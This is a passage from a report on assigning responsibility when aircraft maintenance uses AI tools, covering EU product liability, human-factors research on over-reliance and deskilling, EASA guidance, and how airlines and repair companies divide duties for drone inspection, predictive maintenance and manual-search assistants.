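The European Union's new compensation rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), make manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products without requiring claimants to prove carelessness. The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write them into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Products already on the market remain under the 1985 directive.

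The new directive expressly counts software as a product, settling a long dispute about the old one. Its recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes. A company that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer too, so an airline that builds its own image tool could be liable as one. It is less certain whether a maintenance organisation that trains a purchased model on its own equipment, as in EASA's thermography example, would count as a manufacturer.

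Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property (unless it is used only for professional purposes), and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. An injured passenger could therefore sue a tool's supplier under the directive, but an airline seeking to recover the cost of a damaged aircraft would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

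A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. A claimant could argue that preventing damage is the purpose of an inspection tool. The supplier could answer that people are not entitled to expect a tool to find every crack if it was advertised as finding 90% of them.

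Foreseeable use could matter more. Decades of research show that people tend to accept clean results, so a claimant could argue that a supplier should design its tool with this in mind. A warning in the manual to check every image might not be enough if the supplier also advertised the time saved by not checking them. No court has yet had the chance to decide these arguments about how the directive may apply.

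The claimant would also have to prove that the defect caused the damage. This could be difficult, because the crack was there before anyone used the tool. The claimant would have to show that a tool without the defect would have found the crack in time and that somebody would then have repaired it. The directive makes this somewhat easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, and must presume a defect if the supplier refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The supplier may rebut these presumptions.

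One defence available to suppliers is that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. They cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

Under Article 13 of the directive, a supplier's liability to an injured person is not reduced because someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. If a crack goes undetected because the tool was defective and the inspector was careless, the supplier cannot use the inspector's signature to reduce an injured passenger's compensation. A contract with the airline cannot limit what the supplier owes the passenger either. National law determines how the companies divide the cost among themselves.

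However, a maintenance error can cause an accident after these rights have expired. Claims under the directive generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market or enters service. Japan Airlines Flight 123 crashed because of a faulty repair made seven years earlier. If a tool had approved a repair like that after four years in service, the right to claim against its supplier under the directive would have expired a year before the crash.

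## What a technician needs to reject a recommendation

Whether an inspector deserves blame for accepting a wrong result depends largely on whether they could have rejected it. Formally, they usually could, because the European and American rules described earlier protect the judgement of certifying staff and inspectors. But people have effective authority to disagree with an AI tool only if they meet five conditions.

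Suppose an inspector is looking at infrared images of a rudder panel at 4 a.m., two hours before the aircraft is due to leave. The AI tool has reported no defects, but one image looks slightly odd.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail that night |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | The raw image, the readings or the part itself | The screen shows only "no defect", and the night shift has no login for the raw images |
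| Knowledge of the tool's limits | Knowing which defects and structures the tool handles badly | The panel has an old repair, and nobody told the inspector that the training images included no repaired panels |
| Time | Long enough to examine the evidence and run another test | An ultrasonic test takes 90 minutes, and the panel has to be closed by 5 a.m. |
| Unaided skill | The ability to judge the evidence without the tool | The inspector has read few raw images since the tool arrived and can't tell a faint separation from a reflection |
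| Power to stop the release | The ability to hold the aircraft without suffering for it | The inspector may refuse to sign, but a colleague who delayed a flight over a false alarm lost the next promotion |

One missing condition can be enough to make the inspector accept the result. A raw image is little use to an inspector who lacks the skill to read it or the time to apply that skill.

A deadline also gives an inspector a reason to accept the tool's clean results and dismiss its warnings, since both let the aircraft leave sooner. Either choice can leave a defect in the aircraft.

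### Explanations and confidence scores

Developers often try to provide the first two conditions by adding an explanation to the result, such as a coloured map of the areas that most influenced it, but this has worked less well than one might expect. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice whether or not it was correct. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues review this research and report over-reliance even among experts. They suggest that people are often reassured by having an explanation without thinking about what it says.

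Clean results are also harder to explain. A coloured map can show why the tool marked a crack, and the inspector can look at that spot, but the map has no spot to highlight if the tool found nothing.

Confidence scores have a better record. In McGuirl and Sarter (2006), 30 instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw its current confidence. Those who saw the current confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and more often reversed a response that wasn't working. However, the pilots could see the aircraft react within seconds, and an inspector examining a panel gets no such feedback.

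Confidence scores help only if they are accurate, and a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Scores are also easy to misread when damage is rare. In the earlier example, 2 of the 932 unmarked images, or about 0.2%, contained damage. A score of "99% clear" would mean a 1% chance of damage, nearly five times the average for unmarked images, yet most people would find it reassuring. A list of the 50 unmarked images with the lowest scores might be more useful, because it would show an inspector with an hour to spare where to start.

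### An experiment with 32 airline pilots

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a different kind of support would leave people freer to disagree. They gave 32 professional pilots a simulated flight and a tablet that helped them choose an airport when they could not reach their destination. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

- a baseline version that showed a table of airports, with no advice;
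- a version that recommended up to three airports once a problem arose;
- a version with continuous support, which highlighted possible limitations at nearby airports throughout the flight but recommended none;
- a version that combined continuous support with recommendations.

The advice came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not from machine learning.

The important test was the third of three scenarios, in which a power cut had closed Hamburg airport. The system did not account for traffic, and its first recommendation was Hanover, a poor choice because other flights bound for Hamburg would also go there and fill it up. The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

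| Version | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant. Zhang and Reicherts later wrote in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) that continuous support led to less over-reliance than recommendations, but the experiment was too small to show this. If the two versions had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 30% of the time.

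The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only what was in the table, which did not include traffic. Six of the eight pilots who saw recommendations still overlooked traffic. A general warning about a tool's limits may therefore not be enough to make people think of the missing factor at the right moment. The two who did think of traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options first.

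Highlights could also mislead people. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. Similarly, an image tool that colours harmless paint damage red could draw an inspector's attention away from an uncoloured area.

Recommendations did not clearly save time either. In an engine failure scenario, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster than the baseline group, and those with continuous support about 99 seconds faster. When a passenger fell seriously ill, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although this result was borderline. Many pilots with both had already prepared a plan, which the recommendation confirmed, while those with only the recommendation had to check it from the beginning.

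The experiment is relevant to maintenance because the participants were professionals and the advice was wrong for a reason outside the tool's data, as can happen when a panel has an old repair missing from that data. But each pilot worked alone and made only one decision of this kind, while an inspector may look at hundreds of images in a shift. The results support showing technicians information such as a pump's vibration trend over the previous week before a tool advises replacing the pump, so that they already have some view of its condition.

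Pilots also wanted a different kind of explanation from the one developers usually offer. Seventeen asked what the system took into account, such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it made a particular recommendation. A technician using an image tool might likewise find the note "repaired areas not assessed" more useful than a detailed account of how the model works.

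### How air traffic controllers learn when to check

Air traffic controllers already work with tools they do not fully trust. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed and interviewed controllers at two UK operations rooms. One tool uses the clearances controllers have issued to predict conflicts between aircraft.

The controllers learn from experience and from each other which unusual situations call for a check. They draw on their understanding of how a tool works, and when in doubt they compare its output with that of other tools. They are trained never to rely on tools alone. They work in teams called watches, whose members regularly share shifts, so what one person learns about a tool can reach the rest.

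Technicians could copy much but not all of this. A controller can watch the aircraft on the screen and soon see whether a prediction was reasonable, but an inspector seldom finds out that a clean result was wrong. The maintenance organisation therefore has to collect defects that the tool overlooked, from the developer's tests and from later inspections, and show them to every shift. Night staff and contractors need this most, since they may have no regular team to learn from.

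Procter and Rouncefield describe how skilled people say they decide when to check, and what observers saw them do. They did not measure how often controllers caught a wrong output, so their account does not show how well this checking works.

### Recording a judgement first

A maintenance organisation can require technicians to record their own answer before they see the AI's, which may help them think more independently. Buçinca and colleagues tested this method in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with making people wait for the AI's answer and showing it only if they asked. The 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier. These methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice alongside a simple explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

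*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) is closer to aircraft inspection. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in animals' X-rays with an AI tool. When they had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's, they agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

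Recording their own judgement first therefore made the radiologists less reliant on the advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. In a hangar, the same practice could lead inspectors to reject the tool's correct defect marks as well as its incorrect clean results. This is another reason to require a further test before anyone closes a mark on a critical structure.

The provisional answers did not lengthen the work of the radiologists, who were going to read every X-ray anyway. This finding therefore does not apply to a hangar that bought an image tool to avoid viewing most of the images.

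When troubleshooting, the technician can write down a suspected cause and the evidence for it before opening the assistant. Zhang and Reicherts describe a similar method in an investment experiment. One assistant recommended funds directly, while another asked participants to explain their own plan and then commented on it. Participants who explained their plans had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades, but participants overall were evenly split over which assistant they preferred. Some found direct recommendations a better source of new ideas.

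If a technician suspects only valves but the real fault is a leaking pipe, they need a new idea. An assistant's comments on the valve theory may never mention the pipe. Feedback can also come too late, because people who have settled on a plan find it hard to accept a suggestion that contradicts it. It might work best for the technician to write down a rough theory, read the assistant's comments, and then see the manual's full list of causes before testing anything.

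### Prompts for reflection

A tool can prompt people to reconsider without making them record an answer, but the content of the prompt seems to matter. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Zhang and Reicherts report more success with a chatbot whose questions about a planned purchase led experienced investors to consider points they had neglected, although the questions were fixed and sometimes had little to do with what an investor was thinking.

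A technician about to replace a sensor can easily click "yes" when asked "Are you sure?", but "Which test has the sensor failed?" is harder to answer without checking. If the sensor hasn't failed a test, the technician learns that the replacement is a guess. Nobody has shown that such questions reduce errors in a hangar, and asking them before every routine job would probably teach technicians to type the shortest answer the software accepts.

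### Test defects in routine work

If inspectors must record their own judgement before seeing the tool's result, they can comply by clicking "clear" on every image without inspecting any of them. Airport security can detect this behaviour with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the software then reveals that it was a test.

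A maintenance organisation could add images of known defects to those its tool has left unmarked. This would measure how often inspectors miss defects that the tool has also missed, which organisations rarely know. It might also help inspectors find real damage because they would see defects more often. Volunteers in the 2005 search experiment missed fewer targets when targets were more common.

The organisation would need to add about 101 test images to the 932 unmarked ones so that one in ten of the images the inspector views contains damage. Viewing the test images at a minute each would take an hour and 41 minutes. If the inspector missed the damage in 20 of them, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

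The estimate would be too optimistic if the test defects were easier to see than the damage the tool misses. The organisation should choose test defects from those the tool missed in testing, and keep changing them so that inspectors don't learn to recognise them. The software must also remove every test defect from the maintenance records, or somebody may take a sound panel apart. An inspector who reports real damage must never be left thinking it was a test.

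A cheaper alternative would be for inspectors to begin each shift with ten minutes of practice images, which would never enter an aircraft's records. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) reports that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep reporting rare targets afterwards, when they no longer got feedback. Rarity mainly changed how readily the volunteers reported a target, not how well they could distinguish one, so inspectors who miss less after such practice will probably also raise more false alarms. The volunteers were not aircraft inspectors, and the benefit may not last a whole shift.

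### Loss of unaided skill

None of these methods helps an inspector who can no longer read the raw image. The best-known evidence that AI tools might cause this loss of skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. A colonoscopy uses a camera to examine the bowel, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centres had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen.

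The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This result is worrying, but it does not prove that the doctors lost skill. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so those examined later may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors' workload also grew, from 795 examinations to 1,382 including those done with the tool, and tired doctors may find less. Doctors used to the tool may also have searched less carefully when working without it, a habit that might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

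The result is only a warning for maintenance. Colonoscopy and image inspection both involve searching for subtle signs, but a doctor also steers the camera. Doctors find adenomas in about a quarter of patients, while inspectors see real damage far less often and so get less practice recognizing it. That could make any loss of skill worse, although no one has measured this.

Skill matters most for the images that are hardest to judge. Zhang and Reicherts report that in two of their studies, people often relied on AI advice sensibly when a decision was easy, but over-relied on it much more when the decision was hard. Someone with no firm view of their own has little basis for rejecting the tool's. In another of their studies, over-reliance grew as people used a tool repeatedly, even in short sessions spread over time, so a successful first week is weak evidence that the following year will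 go well.

UK air traffic controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to remain qualified for their sector. Procter and Rouncefield suggest continued hands-on work and rotation between roles to maintain skills if AI systems take over more of the job. European rules require certifying staff to have six months of relevant maintenance experience in every two years, but they do not distinguish work with an AI tool from work without one, so an inspector could meet the requirement without ever judging an image unaided. A maintenance organisation could close this gap itself by scheduling regular inspections without the tool and comparing the results with a later AI reading.

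### Power to stop the release

The right to refuse to sign is worth little if using it damages a technician's career. Even an inspector who is good at spotting the tool's mistakes will be wrong most of the times they doubt it. Suppose the inspector doubts 10 of the 932 unmarked images and orders an ultrasonic test for each. If each of the two defective images has an 80% chance of being among those 10, the tests confirm an average of 1.6 defects per aircraft, and about five tests in six find nothing.

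An inspector can find most of the defects an AI tool misses even if many of their doubts about its results prove unfounded. A manager who judges inspectors by how often their doubts prove justified would regard this inspector as a nuisance. It is more sensible to judge whether each doubt was reasonable given the image. Just culture rules protect staff who report honest mistakes, but a delay to check a panel that turns out to be sound isn't necessarily a mistake or a reportable event, so the employer needs its own policy for such delays.

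The procedure can make it easier for an inspector to disagree with a recommendation by not requiring proof. For example, it could require a second test whenever an inspector has doubts about a critical structure, and have the planning department, rather than the inspector, tell the airline about the delay.

### EASA's human factors guidance

EASA's 2024 concept paper addresses the first two conditions most directly. It names maintenance engineers among the people who need explanations from AI systems. Developers should identify which outputs need explaining, make each explanation clear and valid, and provide more detail on request. An explanation counts as relevant only if it allows the user to judge whether the output is appropriate. A coloured map of a cleared panel usually wouldn't allow a technician to do this.

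These expectations begin at Level 1B. EASA considers existing design guidance sufficient for Level 1A, and it classed its corrosion model as 1A. A planner could therefore receive a low risk score with no explanation of what it was based on, which is another reason to prefer the higher classification.

EASA also advises developers to match the amount of detail in an explanation to the urgency of the task and to the user's experience and trust in the system. It expects people who trust a system to accept shorter explanations. That would save reading time, but an inspector who already trusts the tool too much could get the least information.

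The paper's guidance on error management lists over-reliance first among the ways AI could cause new errors. Developers should design systems that make user errors less likely, tolerate them, and give people a chance to detect them. Many of the suggested methods concern data entry, such as checking that an input has the expected format. These would catch a mistyped panel number, but not an inspector accepting an incorrect finding of no damage, because that input is valid. EASA wrote these objectives for Level 2 systems, although an inspector can over-rely on a Level 1B image tool just as easily.

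EASA suggests that when an AI system replaces one of two people who check each other's work, the organisation should review its procedures to make sure the new check is at least as effective as the old one. In a hangar, this would prevent an airline from counting the tool as a second inspector without evidence.

Under the training provisions, organisations should adapt their training to AI, and users' licences and certificates should take account of it. Instructors, examiners, authority inspectors and top managers should also receive awareness training. Users should learn what to do when a system reports low confidence or conditions outside its design limits. Including managers is sensible because they control how much time an inspector has and what happens after a delay, which a course for inspectors cannot change.

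All of this is still guidance. EASA's 2025 rulemaking proposal also covers human factors, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). EASA says the proposed third issue of the concept paper is the last one planned under its current AI roadmap, so further detail for maintenance will probably have to come from the rules. EASA has suggested that Asia-Pacific authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. An odd image two hours before an aircraft's departure would be a good case to test.

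### The cost of added checks

Pilots told Zhang and Reicherts's research group that they would not trust AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. Technicians are likely to feel the same. If they consider a check pointless, they will soon click to confirm it without doing it, and the record will then show more checking than took place.

One way to save effort is to make the tool flag more possible problems, so that people can check only those and skip the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that shows pathologists every region that might contain a tumour, but not how likely a tumour is. Its designers accepted extra false alarms so that a pathologist who found no tumour in those regions could be fairly sure there was none elsewhere.

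Suppose a hangar lowers its threshold so that the tool marks 250 of the 1,000 images instead of 68, and misses one defect instead of two. Viewing the extra 182 images takes about three hours, compared with more than 15 hours for all 932 unmarked images. But only 8% of the marks (19 of 250) are now correct, down from 26%. Inspectors may start dismissing marks after a glance, and if they wrongly dismiss one more defect than before, the hangar catches no more defects than it did at the old threshold.

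The most demanding checks should be used on structures where a missed defect could be catastrophic. On these, inspectors could record their own judgement before seeing the tool's result, be given test images, and use a second inspection method whenever they are in doubt. They could use the tool more freely on cosmetic damage. Some measures are easy enough to use everywhere, such as showing the raw image beside the result and stating what the tool has not assessed. If an employer cannot give inspectors time for a real check, it should use a qualified tool instead of asking them to sign for a check that nobody could have made in the time available.

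## How maintenance organisations have assigned responsibility

An organisation that uses an AI tool needs to make someone responsible for giving inspectors time, training and raw images. It also needs people to choose and test the tool, review its output, decide when staff may dismiss an alert, sign for the work and monitor the tool's later performance. Airlines and repair companies often state publicly who signs, but none appears to have published a maintenance procedure that assigns all of these duties for an AI tool. The public evidence therefore consists mainly of interviews, company announcements and accounts of regulators' approvals.

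### Public statements by companies and a union

In *FL Technics CEO on Why AI Can't Replace Human Engineers* (Ahmad, 2026), Žilvinas Lapinskas, chief executive of the Lithuanian repair company FL Technics, says that AI "can only help with providing documentation and information" and that a human makes the final decision. Ahmad adds, without quoting Lapinskas, that a certified engineer must verify and sign off each decision. This is broadly right for work that ends in a release certificate, but not for planning decisions.

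The repair company GA Telesis takes the same position for legal reasons. *AI Advises. Humans Decide* (2026) points out that AI cannot hold a mechanic's certificate or explain its conclusions to a regulator. The company also expects AI to become better than people at analysing information in many cases. An engineer would then need a good reason to overrule the tool, and the company does not explain how it would help the engineer find one.

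Alan Steer manages heavy maintenance at Caerdav, a British repair company. In *Can AI Sharpen Aircraft Maintenance Without Replacing Human Expertise?*, Steer (2026) says he is accountable for ensuring that the organisation has the people, skills, equipment and data to do the work safely. This is more useful than a statement about who signs for the work, because it makes a manager answerable for giving inspectors a poorly tested tool.

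In Aviation Maintenance Magazine's article *Human Factors for Maintainers in a Digital World*, Michael Parrish, president of the American company Elliott Aviation, wants technicians to treat AI output as one input among many, supported by clear procedures and cross-checks. The consultant Phillip Jasper suggests a set procedure for resolving conflicts between a tool and an expert, without repercussions for the expert.

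Unions also want people to decide, but they specify what the employer must provide. *Model Contract Language, Job Protection, and Reskilling* (Bonomo, Pitta and Pitta, 2026) is course material for airline negotiators at the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM), which represents airline mechanics and ground staff. It calls a person who merely clicks "approve" "a signature block, not a safeguard". It says reviewers should understand both the work and the system, see the raw data and any contrary evidence, have authority to reject the output and gain nothing by approving it. Its terms would also bar employers from punishing staff for reasonably checking, delaying or overriding a recommendation.

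The union's proposals are for bargaining, and no airline has accepted them. They deal mainly with discipline and jobs but would work equally well for inspections. The companies state that a person decides, and the proposals would let an outsider test whether that person had a real chance to disagree.

### Predictive maintenance at airlines

Delta Air Lines' maintenance division, Delta TechOps, has used machine learning for almost a decade, its head of predictive engineering, Alice Belcher, said at a conference in April 2026. Delta's uses include predicting when parts need maintenance and helping technicians search for information. Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI’s Potential, Limits For MRO* (maintenance, repair and overhaul) covered the conference.

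In a typical arrangement, engineers in an office or control centre review the tool's alerts and request an inspection or replacement when an alert seems credible. A technician then receives an ordinary work order and signs for the work. If the engineers close the alert, nobody at the aircraft receives a work order or signs anything. Delta does not appear to have published who may close an alert or whether a second person reviews closed alerts.

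A prediction used this way supports the approved maintenance programme without replacing any of its inspections, unless the CAMO amends the programme.

Belcher's most detailed example was less critical to safety. Delta built an AI agent that gathers purchase orders and maintenance log pages to prepare warranty claims, after her team studied how the warranty specialists worked. A mistake in a claim costs money, and the company that receives it has a reason to look for errors. Nobody outside the airline has a similar reason to look for a failing pump that a prediction tool missed.

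Aer Lingus is deploying AISmartPlan, a planning platform it adopted through its parent group's accelerator programme, according to Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning*. When a parent group helps introduce a tool, the airline needs to record who decided it was good enough for maintenance planning, because the CAMO remains legally responsible.

Some British organisations see poorly defined responsibilities and reliance on software as risks. The UK CAA's *CAMO Risks 2024/2025* (2025) draws on a questionnaire that asked every UK-approved CAMO to choose ten risks from a list of 25. Missed tasks and poor forecasting ranked fifth, control of subcontractors eighth, and poorly defined responsibilities between CAMOs and groups 22nd. Some respondents added reliance on software, which was not on the list. The survey was not about AI, and the rankings measure how often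 organisations chose a risk, not how much harm it causes.

Manufacturers are also offering such tools. Boeing's new Dataliner platform stores fleet data in each airline's own environment, and Boeing lists a "TechOps AI Agent" among the related products, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Announces New AI-Powered Platform for Aircraft Data Management, Simplifying Maintenance*. This gives the airline control of its data, but it still has to decide who reviews the output.

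Ryan Kee, who oversees maintenance strategy at the regional airline CommuteAir, warned at the April conference that a company might receive answers from a tool that none of its staff understand. Such a company would also struggle to monitor the tool, since fewer alerts could mean healthier aircraft or a worse model.

### Drone inspection with human review

The best public evidence concerns drones that photograph the outside of an aircraft for a general visual inspection, a check for obvious damage. Delta uses drones from the Dutch company Mainblades. The airline sent its evidence to the FAA in autumn 2023 and received acceptance in early 2024, according to Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution*.

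Delta tested the drones against traditional inspections across different shifts, technicians and aircraft types, and invited the FAA to watch. The drone now replaces a close look from a platform, but the maintenance team still examines the aircraft's whole surface by reviewing every photograph, starting while the drone is flying. Delta would not discuss any plans to add AI.

Matthieu Claybrough, chief executive of the French drone company Donecle, describes two ways to get drone inspections approved. An airline can add the drone to its own maintenance manual and show its aviation authority that the method is equivalent to a traditional inspection. The approval can then cover all the airline's aircraft types, but no other airline can use it. Alternatively, the aircraft manufacturer can test the drone and add it to the manual for one aircraft type and task at a time, for use by operators worldwide.

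Claybrough says that the airline carries slightly more responsibility under the first route and the manufacturer under the second, and that insurance changes accordingly. He sells drones, and his remark does not settle who would be liable in court. But the routes differ in who has to defend the claim that a drone inspection is as good as a manual one. Under both routes, the maintenance organisation must still carry out the inspection properly.

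As the manufacturer, Airbus evaluated the use of drones for lightning-strike inspections of the A320 family. AviTrader (2021) describes a three-year programme that included laboratory tests on panels with several paint schemes. Five airlines then performed both manual and drone inspections, and Airbus reviewed the results and shared them with EASA and the FAA. In October 2024, Donecle announced that Boeing and Airbus had authorised its drone for general visual inspections.

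*Les drones d’inspection de Donecle s’essaient à la flotte de Japan Airlines* (Le Journal de l'Aviation, 2026) reports that Japan Airlines is checking images from Donecle's drones against conventional inspections in its own hangars. The airline is doing this even though the drones already appear in manufacturers' manuals. This is a sensible division of work, because a manufacturer can test the method in general, but only the airline can test it with its own lighting, staff and schedules.

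Most of these approvals concern how staff obtain the images. But Jet Aviation (2024), a business aviation company, announced that the Swiss authority had approved its "automated drone and AI technology" for general visual inspections using images. The company did not specify what the AI may decide or who examines images it leaves unmarked, so the announcement is not evidence that software has replaced a human reviewer. Dejan Borota, chief executive of Mainblades, told Aviation Week that regulators' approvals still required people to look at the photographs. Singapore's authority told the magazine, apparently in early 2025, that it had received no request to use AI in drone inspections. It said that an applicant would have to show results similar to or better than an aircraft engineer's.

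Some suppliers hope AI will shorten the human review. Borota says users take 20 to 30 seconds to assess a photograph, and he hopes AI will cut this to under ten. Reviewing 800 photographs takes about five and a half hours at 25 seconds each, and would take just over two at ten seconds. Claybrough plans to go further at a later stage by having AI remove perhaps 500 "easy" images from a technician's 1,000. At 25 seconds each, that would save about three and a half hours.

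Under Borota's plan, a person still sees every photograph, although ten seconds may be too short to do much more than check the tool's marks. Claybrough's plan would have the tool replace half of the human inspection, so it would need tool qualification or other evidence that it can safely clear the images in that half. Claybrough did not expect AI to be fully qualified to complete inspection tasks until about 2028.

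### AI-assisted borescope inspection

A borescope is a thin camera that technicians insert into an engine to inspect blades without taking the engine apart. Steer lists borescope analysis among the uses the industry is already adopting, and GE Aerospace makes the blade inspection tool mentioned earlier. But no airline or repair company appears to have published how it divides duties when using such a tool, or a regulator's approval for the tool to replace a human inspection.

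At the April conference, the aviation investor Stephen Snyder said regulators may not yet be comfortable handing some work to AI, such as borescope inspection. He suggested first using the technology to document engines at the end of a lease, when the owner and the airline may argue over damage costing six or seven figures.

This use can still affect safety, even though nobody relies on the result to release the aircraft. Suppose the airline photographs an engine a month before returning it, while the engine is still flying, and the tool marks a crack in a blade. If the images go only to the leasing department, nobody qualified may compare the crack with the limits in the engine manual.

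Jet Aviation's American drone service could create a similar gap. According to The Air Charter Journal's *Jet Aviation Launches Automated Drone and AI Technology for Aircraft Inspections*, it covers only inspections that the regulations do not require, such as those before a sale or for a warranty claim. A company that offers these inspections should still name someone to report possible safety defects to qualified maintenance staff.

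Borota argues for caution about adding infrared cameras to drones. A general visual inspection covers what somebody can see on the surface, but an infrared camera may show a problem inside the structure, and the airline might then have to ground the aircraft. An airline that does add the cameras therefore has a reason to decide in advance who assesses unexpected findings.

### Assistants for manuals and troubleshooting

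FL Technics sees document search as one of the most promising uses of AI and is also interested in tools that suggest causes of faults. It has a dedicated AI team, invites suppliers to demonstrate products in its hangars and offices, and encourages employees to experiment. Staff may find uses that managers would miss, but finding a chatbot helpful does not show that it uses the current manual. The company could still require approval before anyone uses a tool's answer on an aircraft, but Ahmad does not report whether it does.

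Caerdav already uses AI to troubleshoot defects on large aircraft, according to Steer, who does not say whether the tool is a language model. Under the approved-data rules, such a tool can support the required tests but not replace them.

Another product, webAI Frontline, searches 34,000 pages of manuals on an iPad without an internet connection. AirPro News' *webAI Frontline Cuts Aircraft Manual Search to 20 Minutes* (2026) reports that search time for an engine change fell from 16 hours to 20 minutes, but does not name an independent test. Working offline is useful on a remote stand, but it means somebody must load each manual revision onto every tablet and withdraw tablets that missed an update.

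The records company Bluetail (2026) provides an assistant that links every answer to its source document. This makes answers easy to check, but a technician still has to open the link. Bluetail's Compliance Check looks for missing dates, signatures and other gaps, and the company advertises that it removes the need to compare records manually with tracking reports. For that task, the tool replaces a human check. If it overlooks a missing signature, no one has a linked answer to check.

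The table shows how Delta and FL Technics divide the duties, according to public descriptions. "Not published" means that there appears to be no public description, though the company may well have an internal rule.

| Duty | Predictive maintenance at Delta | Drone inspection at Delta | AI assistants at FL Technics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the tool | Delta TechOps; exact role not published | Delta TechOps | AI team and other staff look for uses; final approval not published |
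| Validate it | Not published | Delta, with evidence reviewed by the FAA | Suppliers demonstrate products; formal tests not published |
| Review its output | Not published | Maintenance team, for every photograph | The person doing the task |
| Dismiss a finding | Not published | Not published | The human decides; required checks not published |
| Sign the work | Authorised maintenance staff, under US rules | Authorised maintenance staff, under US rules | Certified engineer |
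| Monitor later performance | Not published | Not published | Not published |

### Where organisations can record duties

A European maintenance organisation describes its procedures and its managers' duties in a manual called the exposition, which the authority approves. A CAMO has one too, and American airlines and repair stations have their own manuals. A manual needs instructions on AI that staff can follow, such as which images an inspector must open and what test is required before a mark can be dismissed. A general statement such as "we use AI to support decisions" adds little.

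Staff authorisations link those instructions to individual people. For example, an inspector's authorisation could cover a particular image tool on composite panels but exclude repaired panels until the inspector has completed further training. An airline could also authorise named engineers to close predictive alerts. The law may not require this, but it would make a named engineer responsible for the decision even when no maintenance follows.

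The safety-risk assessment should record why the organisation accepts the tool's known errors, who accepted them and when that person will review the decision. It should also cover damage that both the tool and the inspector miss. The UK CAA advises organisations to make sure that safety indicators do not encourage bad behaviour. For instance, a target for fewer false alarms could lead to more missed defects.

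Supplier contracts can require test results, advance notice of updates and access to records after an accident. Bonomo and colleagues argue that an airline should not be able to answer questions about a system by saying that the details belong to the supplier. To be able to give a fuller answer, an airline has to obtain the right to the information before it signs the contract.

When three companies are involved, their contracts may not say who must pass on warnings. For example, an airline may license an image tool from its supplier and ask an outside hangar to use it. If the supplier sends a warning about repaired panels only to the airline, the hangar's inspectors may never see it. The hangar's contract with the airline should therefore name the person who passes on such warnings and require the hangar to reply.

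A decision log should preserve the evidence that was available at the time. For an image inspection, this includes the original image, the tool's result, its version and settings, the inspector's own judgement and the reason for dismissing any finding. Bonomo and colleagues warn that routine deletion and model updates can destroy important context in a disciplinary case. Accident investigators could lose similar context if the supplier can no longer run the old model.

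European rules generally require a maintenance organisation to keep detailed maintenance records for three years, but Japan Airlines Flight 123 crashed because of a faulty repair made seven years earlier. For structures where damage grows slowly, an organisation may need to keep the images in its log for longer than the legal minimum.

### "Advisory only" clauses

Suppliers and employers may try to settle responsibility by calling a tool "advisory only". The phrase can be useful in a manual because it reminds technicians that an AI answer is not approved maintenance data. If it appears in a contract, the supplier may use it to argue that the customer was responsible for checking every output.

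Mainblades (2020) described an arrangement in which its model suggested possible damage in drone photographs and an aircraft engineer made the final assessment. The company reported that the model found 95% of the damage in a proof-of-concept study. For the model's role to be purely advisory, the engineer must also examine the unmarked photographs, where the 5% it missed would be.

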